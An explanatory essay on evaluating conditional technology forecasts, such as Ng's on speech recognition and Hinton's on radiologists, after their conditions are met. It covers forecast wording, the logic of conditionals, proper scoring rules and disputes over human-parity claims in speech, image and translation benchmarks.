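# Evaluating conditional technology forecasts after their condition has been met

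## What a conditional technology forecast claims

A conditional technology forecast has the form "if X, then Y". The condition X is a capability or event that the forecaster supposes has arrived, such as machines reaching some capability, and the outcome Y is a change in the world that will follow. A complete forecast also includes a window, the time after X arrives within which Y should occur, and a probability of Y given X, written P(Y|X). People use such forecasts to make choices before the technology exists, such as which profession to train for. Once X has arrived, anyone can in principle check whether Y followed.

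An evaluation has to start with the forecast's wording, which is often looser than people remember. Well-known forecasts about speech recognition, radiology and translation all lack a probability and a time window, and the radiology forecaster never stated the outcome.

### The forecasts in their makers' words

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke at the CeBIT trade event in Sydney. According to CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, he said speech recognition was about 95 per cent accurate, "depending on the circumstances", and that getting one word in twenty wrong was annoying enough that most people would rarely use it. He called 99 per cent accuracy "a game changer" and predicted that as accuracy rose to 98, 99 and then 99.9 per cent, "all of us in the room will go from barely using it today" to using it all the time.

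Ng's reason was about errors, and simple arithmetic supports it up to a point. If errors strike words independently, a twenty-word text message has no errors 36 per cent of the time at 95 per cent accuracy and 82 per cent of the time at 99 per cent. But he left open nearly everything an evaluator would want to know. He named no test of accuracy, although he clearly knew that accuracy depends on the setting, since he said he wouldn't even try dictating a message in a noisy car. "All of us in the room" referred to an audience at a technology event. He also didn't quantify "all the time" or give a date.

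Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, was blunter in 2016, at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, would outdo radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He also said that people should stop training radiologists now, and compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and has not yet looked down.

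Some copies of this statement leave out the ten years. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, replaces them with an ellipsis. A reader of that version would call the forecast due in 2021, while a reader of the longer version would wait until 2026. Evaluations should use the longer version. Hinton meant to include the ten years, since he gave the same two numbers to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*.

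The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates two claims that Hinton combined: a prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task in radiology and remove the need for human intervention in it, and a prescription to stop training radiologists. Gans considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise but the prescription largely outside it, because the number of radiologists a country needs depends on much besides who reads the images.

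Gans's distinction also makes it clear that Hinton's five or ten years apply only to the condition, that deep learning does better than radiologists. Listeners have to infer the outcome, a falling need for radiologists, from his advice. The advice fits the ten-year date fairly well. The New Republic reports that an American radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college, so a student who began medical school in 2016 would have finished around the end of Hinton's ten years. But this is a reconstruction of his reasoning. He never said how soon demand for radiologists would fall after better software arrived, or by how much.

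Hinton and others have since specified what his statement left unclear. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* restated it as a testable claim that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements for a trained physician. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In the 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had forecast that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years.

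One of these versions can easily be true while another is false. Software could become better than radiologists at reading images while a radiologist still reads every scan. Radiologists could also stop reading scans while hospitals still employ just as many of them for other work.

The date has also moved. The New Republic reports that in 2023 Hinton predicted parity with radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which means 2033 to 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", though he meant the figure loosely. Tripling the five years in his 2016 forecast gives 2031. An evaluator can treat each restatement as a new forecast with its own date, but none of them can replace the 2016 forecast.

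No single dated statement about translation has exactly the form "once machines translate as well as people, the profession or the need for languages will shrink". The closest one about the need for languages is in Alec Ross's article *The Language Barrier Is About to Fall*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 29 January 2016. Ross, a former senior adviser for innovation to the US Secretary of State, wrote that within ten years earpieces would whisper nearly simultaneous translations in the speaker's own voice, "eliminating the very concept of a language barrier". He expected the next wave of globalisation to open up communication "by removing the need for a shared language", so that Korean and Mandarin speakers meeting in Brazil would no longer fall back on English.

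Ross was more careful about whether people would stop learning languages. In The Independent's *Language barriers may be consigned to history by earpiece gadget*, he said he expected some kind of effect, but added, "Exactly what, I don't know."

The best evidence on the profession is a debate that the translation-industry organisation TAUS held in 2016. In TAUS's *The Future Does Not Need Translators*, the computational linguist Khalil Sima'an expected machines to handle most standard translation tasks in less than two decades, at least between many of the economically dominant languages. He thought that most of the traditional industry would "bear the brunt of this automation". Alex Waibel, a computer scientist in the same debate, expected superhuman performance in some uses within a decade or two, but he thought that the volume of translated material would grow and that people would keep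 a role in the work. The two experts roughly agreed about what machines would be able to do (X) but disagreed about how this would affect the profession (Y).

The same TAUS article credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with predicting that by 2029 machine translation would be good enough to replace most human translators. It cites a 2011 interview, HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, which includes the date and the condition but not the outcome. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human levels of translation quality by 2029, but he denied that they would replace translators and thought that demand for language work would rise.

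The translation conditional is therefore a reconstruction, based mainly on Ross and Sima'an: if machine translation reaches human quality, people will have less need for a shared language and for professional translators. It is a fair statement of an idea in circulation in 2016, but it should not count for or against any individual's forecasting record.

| Forecast | Condition (X) | Outcome (Y) | Window after X | Probability |
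|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015 | Speech recognition goes from about 95% to 99% accuracy; no test named | People go from rare use to use "all the time"; no measure named | None | None ("I think") |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists, by 2021 or perhaps 2026; no test named | Implied by his advice: less need for new radiologists | None | None ("completely obvious") |
| Translation, reconstructed from 2016 | Machines translate as well as people, by 2026 (Ross) or before 2036 (Sima'an) | Less need of a shared language and of standard professional translation | None | None |

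The empty fourth column is easy to overlook because Hinton and the translation forecasters did give dates, but only for when the capability should arrive. They set no deadline for the consequence to follow, so a defender of the forecast can always ask for more time.

### How a forecast about speech and images became "50% voice search"

Another of Ng's forecasts about speech shows the risk of evaluating forecasts from quotations. At a meetup in San Francisco in September 2014, he said that Baidu expected half of queries to be "on speech or images" in five years. VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014) includes this sentence and his remark that one in ten Baidu queries already came by speech. Fast Company ran a similar quotation that month, which Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* reproduces, but with a condition before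 the forecast: "If progress continues at its current rate". Those words are outside the article's quotation marks, so they may be the reporter's and not Ng's. The share would have had to grow by 38 per cent a year to rise from a tenth of queries to a half in five years, ignoring the much smaller share for images.

Mary Meeker, an analyst at the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, then repeated the sentence in her widely read Internet Trends report of 2016. She kept the mention of images and added the year 2020. In July 2016, a marketing article in The Drum (2016) stated that half of all searches would be "performed by voice" by 2020, without mentioning images or citing a source. By 3 November, a conference attendee had tweeted the voice-only version and attributed it to comScore, a company that measures online audiences. Edit, a marketing agency, put the tweet on its site and presented the forecast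 as comScore's view. Bizibl's *Just say it* also cites no source beyond "ComScore says".

SISTRIX, a search-analytics company, traced the citations back and found that comScore's own study of voice technology does not contain the figure. In January 2020, when both versions of the forecast had already come due, Brodie Clark, who works in search marketing, emailed comScore about it. The company replied that it had not published the prediction and that it came from Ng.

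Each change altered what would count as success. Dropping images made the forecast harder to satisfy, because voice searches alone can't reach half of all searches unless voice and image searches together do. Changing "five years" to 2020 allowed a few extra months. Removing the condition about the rate of progress left no ground for treating the forecast as void if progress slowed. It is also unclear whose searches Ng meant. He was speaking for Baidu, and Clark quotes a colleague's observation that Chinese speakers have more reason to talk to their phones because typing characters is slower. Marketers elsewhere applied the number to their own customers without comment. It would be wrong to score "50% by 2020" as a miss by comScore, which did not originate the forecast, or by Ng, whose claim was different.

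### Three ways to read "if X, then Y"

A conditional forecast is ambiguous even when it is quoted exactly. It can be read as a material conditional, a conditional probability, or a causal claim.

The material conditional is the one in elementary logic textbooks. It treats "if X, then Y" as equivalent to "not X, or Y", so the sentence is false only when X holds and Y fails. Awkwardly, this makes the sentence true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) gives the example of John, who was not in Paris yesterday. On the material reading, the claim that if he was in Paris yesterday, he will be in Milan tomorrow is then true regardless of his travel plans.

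For forecasts the trouble shows up in the probabilities. The material conditional is true whenever X fails, and also when X and Y both hold, so its probability is

P(not X) + P(X) × P(Y|X).

Suppose a forecaster thinks capability X has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and that outcome Y has only a 20 per cent chance of following if it does. The material conditional "if X, then Y" then has a probability of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92. The forecaster could announce 92 per cent confidence in "if X, then Y" while believing that Y would probably not follow X. Hardly anyone who hears a forecast interprets it as a material conditional.

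The rival reading takes the forecaster's confidence to be the conditional probability itself:

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

which is 20 per cent in the example. Philosophers know the idea that the probability of a conditional equals this ratio as Adams's thesis, after Ernest Adams. Psychologists know it as "the Equation", and *Understanding Conditionals in the East* describes it as a cornerstone of recent work on how people reason. The experimental support is good but not uniform. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, judge it strong where the condition is relevant to the outcome, as it is in any sensible technology forecast.

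In 1976, David Lewis found a problem with Adams's thesis. It follows from two assumptions: "if X, then Y" is an ordinary proposition, true or false in every possible case, and its probability always equals P(Y|X), even after one learns something new. Under these assumptions, the conditional has probability P(Y | X and Y) = 1 given Y, and P(Y | X and not Y) = 0 given not-Y. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y). The probability of "if X, then Y" would therefore have to equal the probability of Y, regardless of X. This is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

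In a paper he presented in Paris in 1935, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian founder of the subjective theory of probability, proposed that a conditional can have a third value besides true and false. On his account, "if X, then Y" is true if X and Y both hold, false if X holds and Y does not, and null if X does not hold. Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018), in *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, note that his favourite word for the third value was "void".

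His model was a bet on Y given X. The bettor wins if both happen and loses if X happens without Y. If X never happens, the bet is called off and the money is returned. The philosopher W. V. Quine later described conditional assertions similarly, writing that when the condition turns out false, the assertion is "as if it had never been made".

| X | Y | Material conditional | De Finetti's conditional | Bet on Y given X |
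|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Occurs | True | True | Won |
| Holds | Fails | False | False | Lost |
| Fails | Occurs | True | Void | Off, stake returned |
| Fails | Fails | True | Void | Off, stake returned |

The bet also explains where the conditional probability comes from. Let a ticket cost p. It pays 1 if X and Y both happen, pays nothing if X happens without Y, and returns its price if X fails. The price is fair when it equals the expected receipts:

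p = P(X and Y) + p × (1 − P(X)).

Solving for p gives P(X and Y) / P(X), which is P(Y|X). The price doesn't depend on how likely X is, so two people who strongly disagree about whether a capability will arrive can still agree on the ticket's price.

Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Since the 1960s, psychologists who asked people to fill in truth tables for "if" sentences have found that many call the cases with a false condition irrelevant. For decades, textbooks called this pattern the "defective" truth table. Baratgin and colleagues compared participants' answers with nine three-valued systems from logic and neighbouring fields, and de Finetti's came closest. That is a reason to make his table the default for public forecasts, since most of their audience are not logicians.

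Once X has arrived, much of this dispute stops mattering. The last two rows of the table no longer apply, and in the first two the material conditional and de Finetti's conditional have the same values. The probabilities also agree, since the probability of "not X, or Y", given X, is P(Y|X). According to Égré and colleagues, even Adams, who doubted that "true" has a clear sense for conditionals, conceded that people feel compelled to call a conditional verified when they see both parts hold, and falsified when the condition holds and the consequent fails. On either reading, the forecast is a miss if X occurs and Y does not occur within the window.

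On the causal reading, X brings about Y, and the relevant comparison is with a world in which X did not happen and everything else stayed the same. Ng evidently meant his forecast causally, since he explained why fewer errors would lead to more use. But if accuracy reached 99 per cent and use rose sharply, the forecast would still come true even if cheaper devices or better microphones had caused the increase.

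A miss doesn't settle the causal claim either. If use stayed flat, greater accuracy may still have pushed it up while something else held it down. A miss does refute the stronger claim that accuracy alone is enough to increase use, but few forecasters mean that. We see only what happened with X, not what would have happened without it, so the outcome alone can't test whether X causes Y. For the same reason, betting prices on Y given X can mislead someone who is deciding whether to bring X about.

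### Putting a number on a miss

A forecast stated without a probability can be judged simply as true, false or void. A forecast that gives a probability needs a finer grade, because if the outcome doesn't occur, a forecast of 99 per cent was much further off than one of 60 per cent.

The most common measure, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For one yes-or-no forecast, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the mean of their individual scores (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*), and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave Y a probability of 0.9 conditional on X, and X occurred but Y did not. The score is (0.9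 − 0)² = 0.81. If Y had occurred, it would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. In the same example, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.1 to Y not happening, so the score is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. If Y had happened, the score would have been −ln 0.9, about 0.11. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the log score has no upper limit and is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to something that happened.

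Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that Y has probability q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse. The plain distance between p and the result is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, so a forecaster who believed 0.6 would do best to report 1.

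To score conditional forecasts, Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo, in *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules*, multiply the ordinary penalty by an indicator that is 1 if the condition held and 0 if it failed. A void forecast then receives no penalty, just as de Finetti's bet returns the stake. Forecasters still minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually hold, because multiplying the expected penalty by the chance of X does not change which forecast minimises it. This requires that the forecaster gives X some chance and cannot influence it. A set of conditional forecasts is coherent if no combination of bets at the forecaster's own prices guarantees a loss. Biazzo and colleagues prove that, for any bounded rule of this type, a set is coherent exactly when no other set of numbers would score at least as well in every possible case.

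Void forecasts, those whose condition was not met, should be left out of a forecaster's average Brier score, because a penalty of zero is also a perfect score. If a forecaster makes ten conditional forecasts, and only two have their condition met and score 0.36 each, the average over those two is 0.36. Including the eight void forecasts as zeros lowers the average to 0.072, which makes the forecaster look much more accurate only because most of the conditions were not met.

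None of this applies directly to Ng, Hinton or Ross, who gave no probabilities. An evaluator can supply them, but the choice affects the score. If the evaluator takes "completely obvious" to mean 0.95, a failed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0. At 0.99, the Brier score rises slightly to 0.98, while the log score rises to 4.6. The difference comes from the evaluator's guess about what the phrase means, so anyone who publishes the score should publish the guess with it.

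## Deciding whether the condition was met

Before scoring a conditional forecast, an evaluator has to settle whether its condition was met. Ng, Hinton and the translation forecasters didn't name a test, so this takes some work. The evaluator should first write down the condition in the forecaster's own words, then choose a test, which consists of a set of recordings, images or texts, a way of counting errors, and a group of people to compare with. The evaluator should then find the date on which a system first passed and ask whether the test measures what the forecaster meant.

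Evaluators should decide whether the condition was met before they check whether the predicted outcome, Y, occurred. An evaluator who already knows that Y didn't occur can protect the forecaster by interpreting the condition strictly, since a forecast is void if its condition wasn't met. An evaluator who wants to count the forecast as wrong can instead accept the first press release that says the condition was met.

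Such announcements usually claim human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as people on a stated test. Disputes over the well-known parity claims for speech, images and translation have mostly concerned the human baseline and the choice of test material, and much less often the machine's score.

### Speech: equal to people at 94 per cent

Microsoft made its claim in October 2016, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested a system on recorded telephone calls from an evaluation set of NIST, the US standards institute. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.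 On Switchboard, the system and the professional transcribers both scored 5.9 per cent, though the system made about a dozen fewer errors in more than 21,000 words.

Microsoft's researchers measured the human error rate by adding the test recordings, without comment, to an ordinary week's work at a large vendor the company already paid to transcribe its data. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. The researchers presented the result as the error rate of a trained professional doing industry-standard work. That is a sensible comparison for someone thinking of replacing a transcription service, but a poor estimate of how well people can follow a phone call when they try.

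*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's attempt to measure how accurately people can transcribe speech at their best. Three transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of the three made far fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, especially on CallHome.

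| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system had lower error rates than Microsoft had measured for humans on both parts of the test, but IBM still denied that it had reached human parity. Each company was right by the human error rate it used. That rate depends heavily on how much care the transcribers take. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study of similar calls, which found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 per cent for very careful transcription and 9.6 per cent for quick transcription.

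The date also depends on which human error rate is the standard. Systems reached parity on Switchboard in October 2016 if the standard is Microsoft's transcribers, but if it is IBM's best transcriber, they reached it in August 2017, when Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent on the same calls. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight conversations, so part of a system's score reflects training on those speakers' voices.

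The parity announcement of 2016 does not show that Ng's condition was met, because his threshold was 99 per cent accuracy, not parity with professional transcribers. An error rate of 5.9 per cent means roughly 94 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than the 95 per cent that Ng found too annoying for regular use. Professional transcribers would also fall short of 99 per cent on these calls.

When he gave his starting figure of 95 per cent accuracy in 2015, the best systems still made errors on about 8 per cent of the words in Switchboard. He was probably thinking of easier speech, such as one person speaking clearly into a phone. The closest match among the standard public tests is read speech, such as audiobook recordings.

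In 2026, speech recognition is close to Ng's figure on read speech but has not reached it. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) puts the overall error rate at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, at about 4.4 per cent in November 2026. The best system makes errors on around 2 per cent of words in read speech and 5 to 12 per cent in spontaneous speech. Progress is still quick. In March 2026 the best average error rate on short English recordings was 5.42 per cent, according to the leaderboard's own paper, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Ng mentioned 98 per cent accuracy as a step on the way, so an evaluator could fairly say that recognition of read speech has reached that step.

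Other kinds of speech are harder. The voice-AI company Hume AI tested 40 systems on new recordings with transcripts that several people had checked, and published the results in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026). Even the ten best systems' performance varied a great deal with the setting.

| Kind of English speech | Word error rate, ten best systems |
|---|---|
| With music in the background | 2.6–4.0% |
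| Native accents | 4.4–7.0% |
| Natural conversation | 6.5–8.8% |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian or Nigerian English | 6.6–13.0% |
| With noise in the background | 12.5–19.5% |

Few users get the average performance across such conditions. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test with 14 English accents, several models had error rates more than ten percentage points higher on their worst accent than on their best.

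Some errors matter more than others, so Harrington and colleagues examined how errors affected the meaning. They used CrisperWhisper, an open model that is good but not among the leaders, to transcribe existing recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester speaking in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10 per cent of the transcripts. Of these, 59 per cent were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 88.5 per cent of the substitutions changed the meaning. Multiplying the three figures gives about one meaning-changing substitution in every twenty words, the same rate Ng complained about in 2015.

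People also fall short of 99 per cent in difficult conditions. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 listeners to transcribe noisy recordings. The listeners got 85.6 per cent of the words right, and the best system got 95.0 per cent, still well short of Ng's threshold. The test used only 30 speech files, but the gap between the system and the listeners is large.

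Near 99 per cent, the public tests become unreliable. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, also at Hume AI, looked for mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a widely used test built from European Parliament speeches (*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, 2026). They flagged a word when four independent models all disagreed with the reference in the same way, and found probable mistakes in roughly 3 per cent of the reference words. A system that wrote down exactly what the speakers said would therefore score only about 97 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to reproduce mistakes in the reference. The highest-scoring open models reproduce some of them, leaving out spoken words that the reference omits. They also sometimes supply the right number where the researchers had silenced it in the recording.

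### Images: one annotator's score, and what it has to do with X-rays

In February 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web, compared with about 5.1 per cent for people. The system made five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

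"People" here meant essentially one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test. A second annotator with less practice labelled 258 images and got 12 per cent wrong. Even if we take Karpathy as the standard, 1,500 images are too few to measure so small a difference. The standard error of his score is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 percentage points, and the machine's lead was less than 0.2 points. Kaiming He's team cautioned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

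The result has little bearing on whether Hinton's condition was met. Many ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which people get wrong mainly because they don't know the names. Missing a tumour does far more harm than naming the wrong breed, and the radiologist's task is different. A radiologist looks for a small abnormality that most scans do not contain, may find several at once, compares the scan with earlier ones, and doesn't get five guesses.

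Direct tests against radiologists are more useful, though the answer depends on how much of the job they include. In 2017 a Stanford team compared a system called CheXNet with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the system got 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The test used the other radiologists' opinions as the correct answers, which is a weak standard. A Google study in *Nature* in January 2020 used a better one, establishing who had breast cancer from biopsies and later follow-up. Its system ranked mammograms by cancer risk more accurately than each of the six radiologists did.

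AI did worse on broader tests. *Radiology's Last Exam*, from September 2025, asked for diagnoses of 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Board-certified radiologists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so we can't use that result to judge what models could do when Hinton's ten years ran out in late 2026. But it does show that AI's success at detecting pneumonia and reading mammograms had not extended to the whole field by 2025.

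### Translation: parity as a difference that nobody found

Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) quotes in full the definition behind this claim. Raters score human and machine translations of the same texts, and the machine has achieved parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the two sets of scores.

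This definition makes parity easier to claim when there is less data. Suppose that raters prefer the human translation in 55 per cent of comparisons, leaving out ties. With 189 comparisons, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is not significant, so the machine counts as having reached parity. With 1,000 comparisons, the same preference gives a p-value below 0.01, so the machine no longer counts, even though the translations are the same. A better definition would set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and would require enough data to rule out anything larger.

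Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw single sentences in random order. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that showing sentences in isolation hid the machine's mistakes, because the system translated each sentence separately while human translators read the whole article. They hired professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations, but only for articles originally written in Chinese, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents.

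When raters judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the human translation 86 times and the machine translation 103 times, which is not a significant difference. With whole documents, they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine translation 74 times, a significant difference. Raters who judged only the quality of the English preferred the human translation in both settings. An article about an app illustrates why the judgments of meaning changed. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, each of which might seem acceptable in a single sentence.

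Toral and colleagues found another problem in the test material. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier to translate back into English. Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, shown in their original order. The evaluators ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's for text originally written in Chinese, but ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, though not significantly, for text originally written in English.

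The raters' expertise also affected the results. On text originally written in Chinese, professionals ranked the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's, by 2.25 to 1.20 on the ranking scale. Non-professionals saw a smaller gap of 1.32 to 0.94, which was not significant. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only five raters, with modest agreement among them. But Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings, keeping only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and the human translations were again significantly ahead. The claim therefore failed on Microsoft's own data once the easier half was removed.

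These studies concern a system from 2018. Translation has improved greatly since then, and the test has changed too. Microsoft took its sentences from the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual conference that evaluates machine translation. By 2025 the organisers were deliberately choosing harder texts and supplying whole documents, and they subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. A forecaster who writes "parity at WMT" therefore has to name the year, because the same system could pass one edition and fail a later one.

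### One good answer is not consistency

A system can also pass a fair test on average but fail unpredictably. In the speech study by Harrington and colleagues, the same model transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It could evidently recognise both names, but users could not rely on it to do so every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in language models, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to each model six times. The single-try score is the share of all answers that are correct. The consistency score is the probability that all sixteen answers are correct when four are chosen at random for each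 question in a family.

A single wrong answer can greatly lower a consistency score. Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly every time and the fourth correctly on five of six tries. Its single-try score for the family is 96 per cent. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 exclude the wrong one, so its consistency score for the family is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

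The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 85.8 per cent on consistency. The gap was wider for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on a single try and 63.0 per cent on consistency, with refusals to answer accounting for about four points of the loss. Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore roughly level with a person by the usual standard of one try each, but that standard doesn't show that it makes at least one error in more than a third of the families.

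Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Each person also answered a question only once, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models'. People get tired and careless, and might also do badly if they answered sixteen times. A conditional forecast should therefore state which score its condition refers to. Consistency is more relevant if the expected outcome depends on people no longer checking the machine's work, as it did in Hinton's forecast.

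### The letter and the intent

An evaluator can judge a condition literally, checking only whether a system passed the stated test, or by its intent, checking whether the capability the forecaster had in mind now exists.

The argument for judging a condition by its literal wording is that this stops people from changing the test after they see the result. Every test has flaws, so someone who dislikes a result can always find one and ask for a harder test. If that is allowed without limit, no condition will ever count as met, and the forecasts that depend on them can't be scored. Using the literal wording also lets two people who disagree about the forecast agree on whether its condition was met.

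Judging a condition by its literal wording works only if the wording specifies a test, and a loosely worded condition is easy to satisfy. Ng's condition was 99 per cent accuracy in speech recognition, but he did not specify what kind of speech. Computers already recognised more than 99 per cent of spoken digits in the 1990s, so on the most literal reading his condition was met about twenty years before he stated it. Judging by what the forecaster meant avoids counting such a narrow test, but the evaluator must then infer that meaning and can choose an interpretation that supports the verdict they prefer.

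Some objections to a parity claim are corrections, and others are new demands. Toral and colleagues made a correction when they removed the sentences originally written in English, because they were applying Microsoft's own definition to the material the claim was supposed to be about. Asking the same system to translate poetry would be a new demand, because Microsoft had claimed parity only for news. IBM's reply on speech falls between the two, since Microsoft had said plainly that its standard was ordinary professional work. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the forecaster would have accepted the objection before the result was known.

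Since neither way of judging is safe alone, evaluators should record both verdicts, each with its date and the evidence for it.

| Condition | By the letter | By the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at 99% (Ng) | No test named; met in the 1990s if spoken digits count | Not met by November 2026: about 98% on read speech, less in conversation and noise |
| Deep learning does better than radiologists (Hinton) | No test named; met for pneumonia on X-rays in 2017 and for mammograms in 2020 | Not met across the field in September 2025; later models need a new test |
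| Machines translate as well as people (reconstructed) | Met in March 2018 for Chinese–English news, by Microsoft's definition | Not met by that system; later systems need a new test |

The date on which the condition was met also needs care, because a laboratory may measure a result months before publishing it, and the public may wait longer still to use the system. For a forecast about what ordinary people will do, such as Ng's, the window should start when they can get the technology, because nobody can change their habits in response to an unreleased system. For a forecast about what students should train for, publication may be the better starting point, since students can act on the news alone.

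The two verdicts can lead to very different scores. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave a probability of 0.9 that demand for translators would fall within five years of human parity, and it did not fall. If we read the condition literally, it was met in March 2018, the window closed in March 2023, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. If we go by the condition's intent, the 2018 system did not meet it. The forecast is then void unless a later system met the condition, in which case the five years start from that later date and may still be running.

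## Measuring what followed in speech, radiology and translation

After establishing when the condition was met, an evaluator has to measure the outcome. Ng, Hinton and the translation forecasters named no measure, so the evaluator must choose one, preferably before looking at the figures. It should track the predicted change among the people the forecaster had in mind, although the data that are easiest to find often track something else. It should also have been collected in the same way for years.

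| Forecast | What should change | Measure that fits | Easier measure that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | How often people speak to their devices | Share of messages and searches made by voice | Share of people who use a voice assistant at all |
| Hinton | The need for new radiologists | Vacancies and pay, alongside the number of radiologists | Number of AI products on the market |
| Translation, the profession | The need for standard professional translation | Translators' jobs, pay and rates per word | Job counts that combine translators with interpreters |
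| Translation, shared languages | The need to know a foreign language | Job adverts that ask for one | Use of translation apps |

### Speech: searches, dictation and typists

Ng forecast that use would go from rare to constant. Figures published around 2020 that seemed relevant to this forecast varied widely. SISTRIX reported that 65 per cent of people in the United States used at least one voice assistant. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* cites an Adobe survey in which 48 per cent of US adults used voice for general web searches. The same article puts the share of searches made by voice at about 13 per cent in 2019, but attributes this figure only to "some estimations".

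All of these figures could be true at once. Someone who asks a phone about the weather once a week counts as a user but adds few voice searches to the total. The share of searches fits Ng's forecast best, but it has the weakest source.

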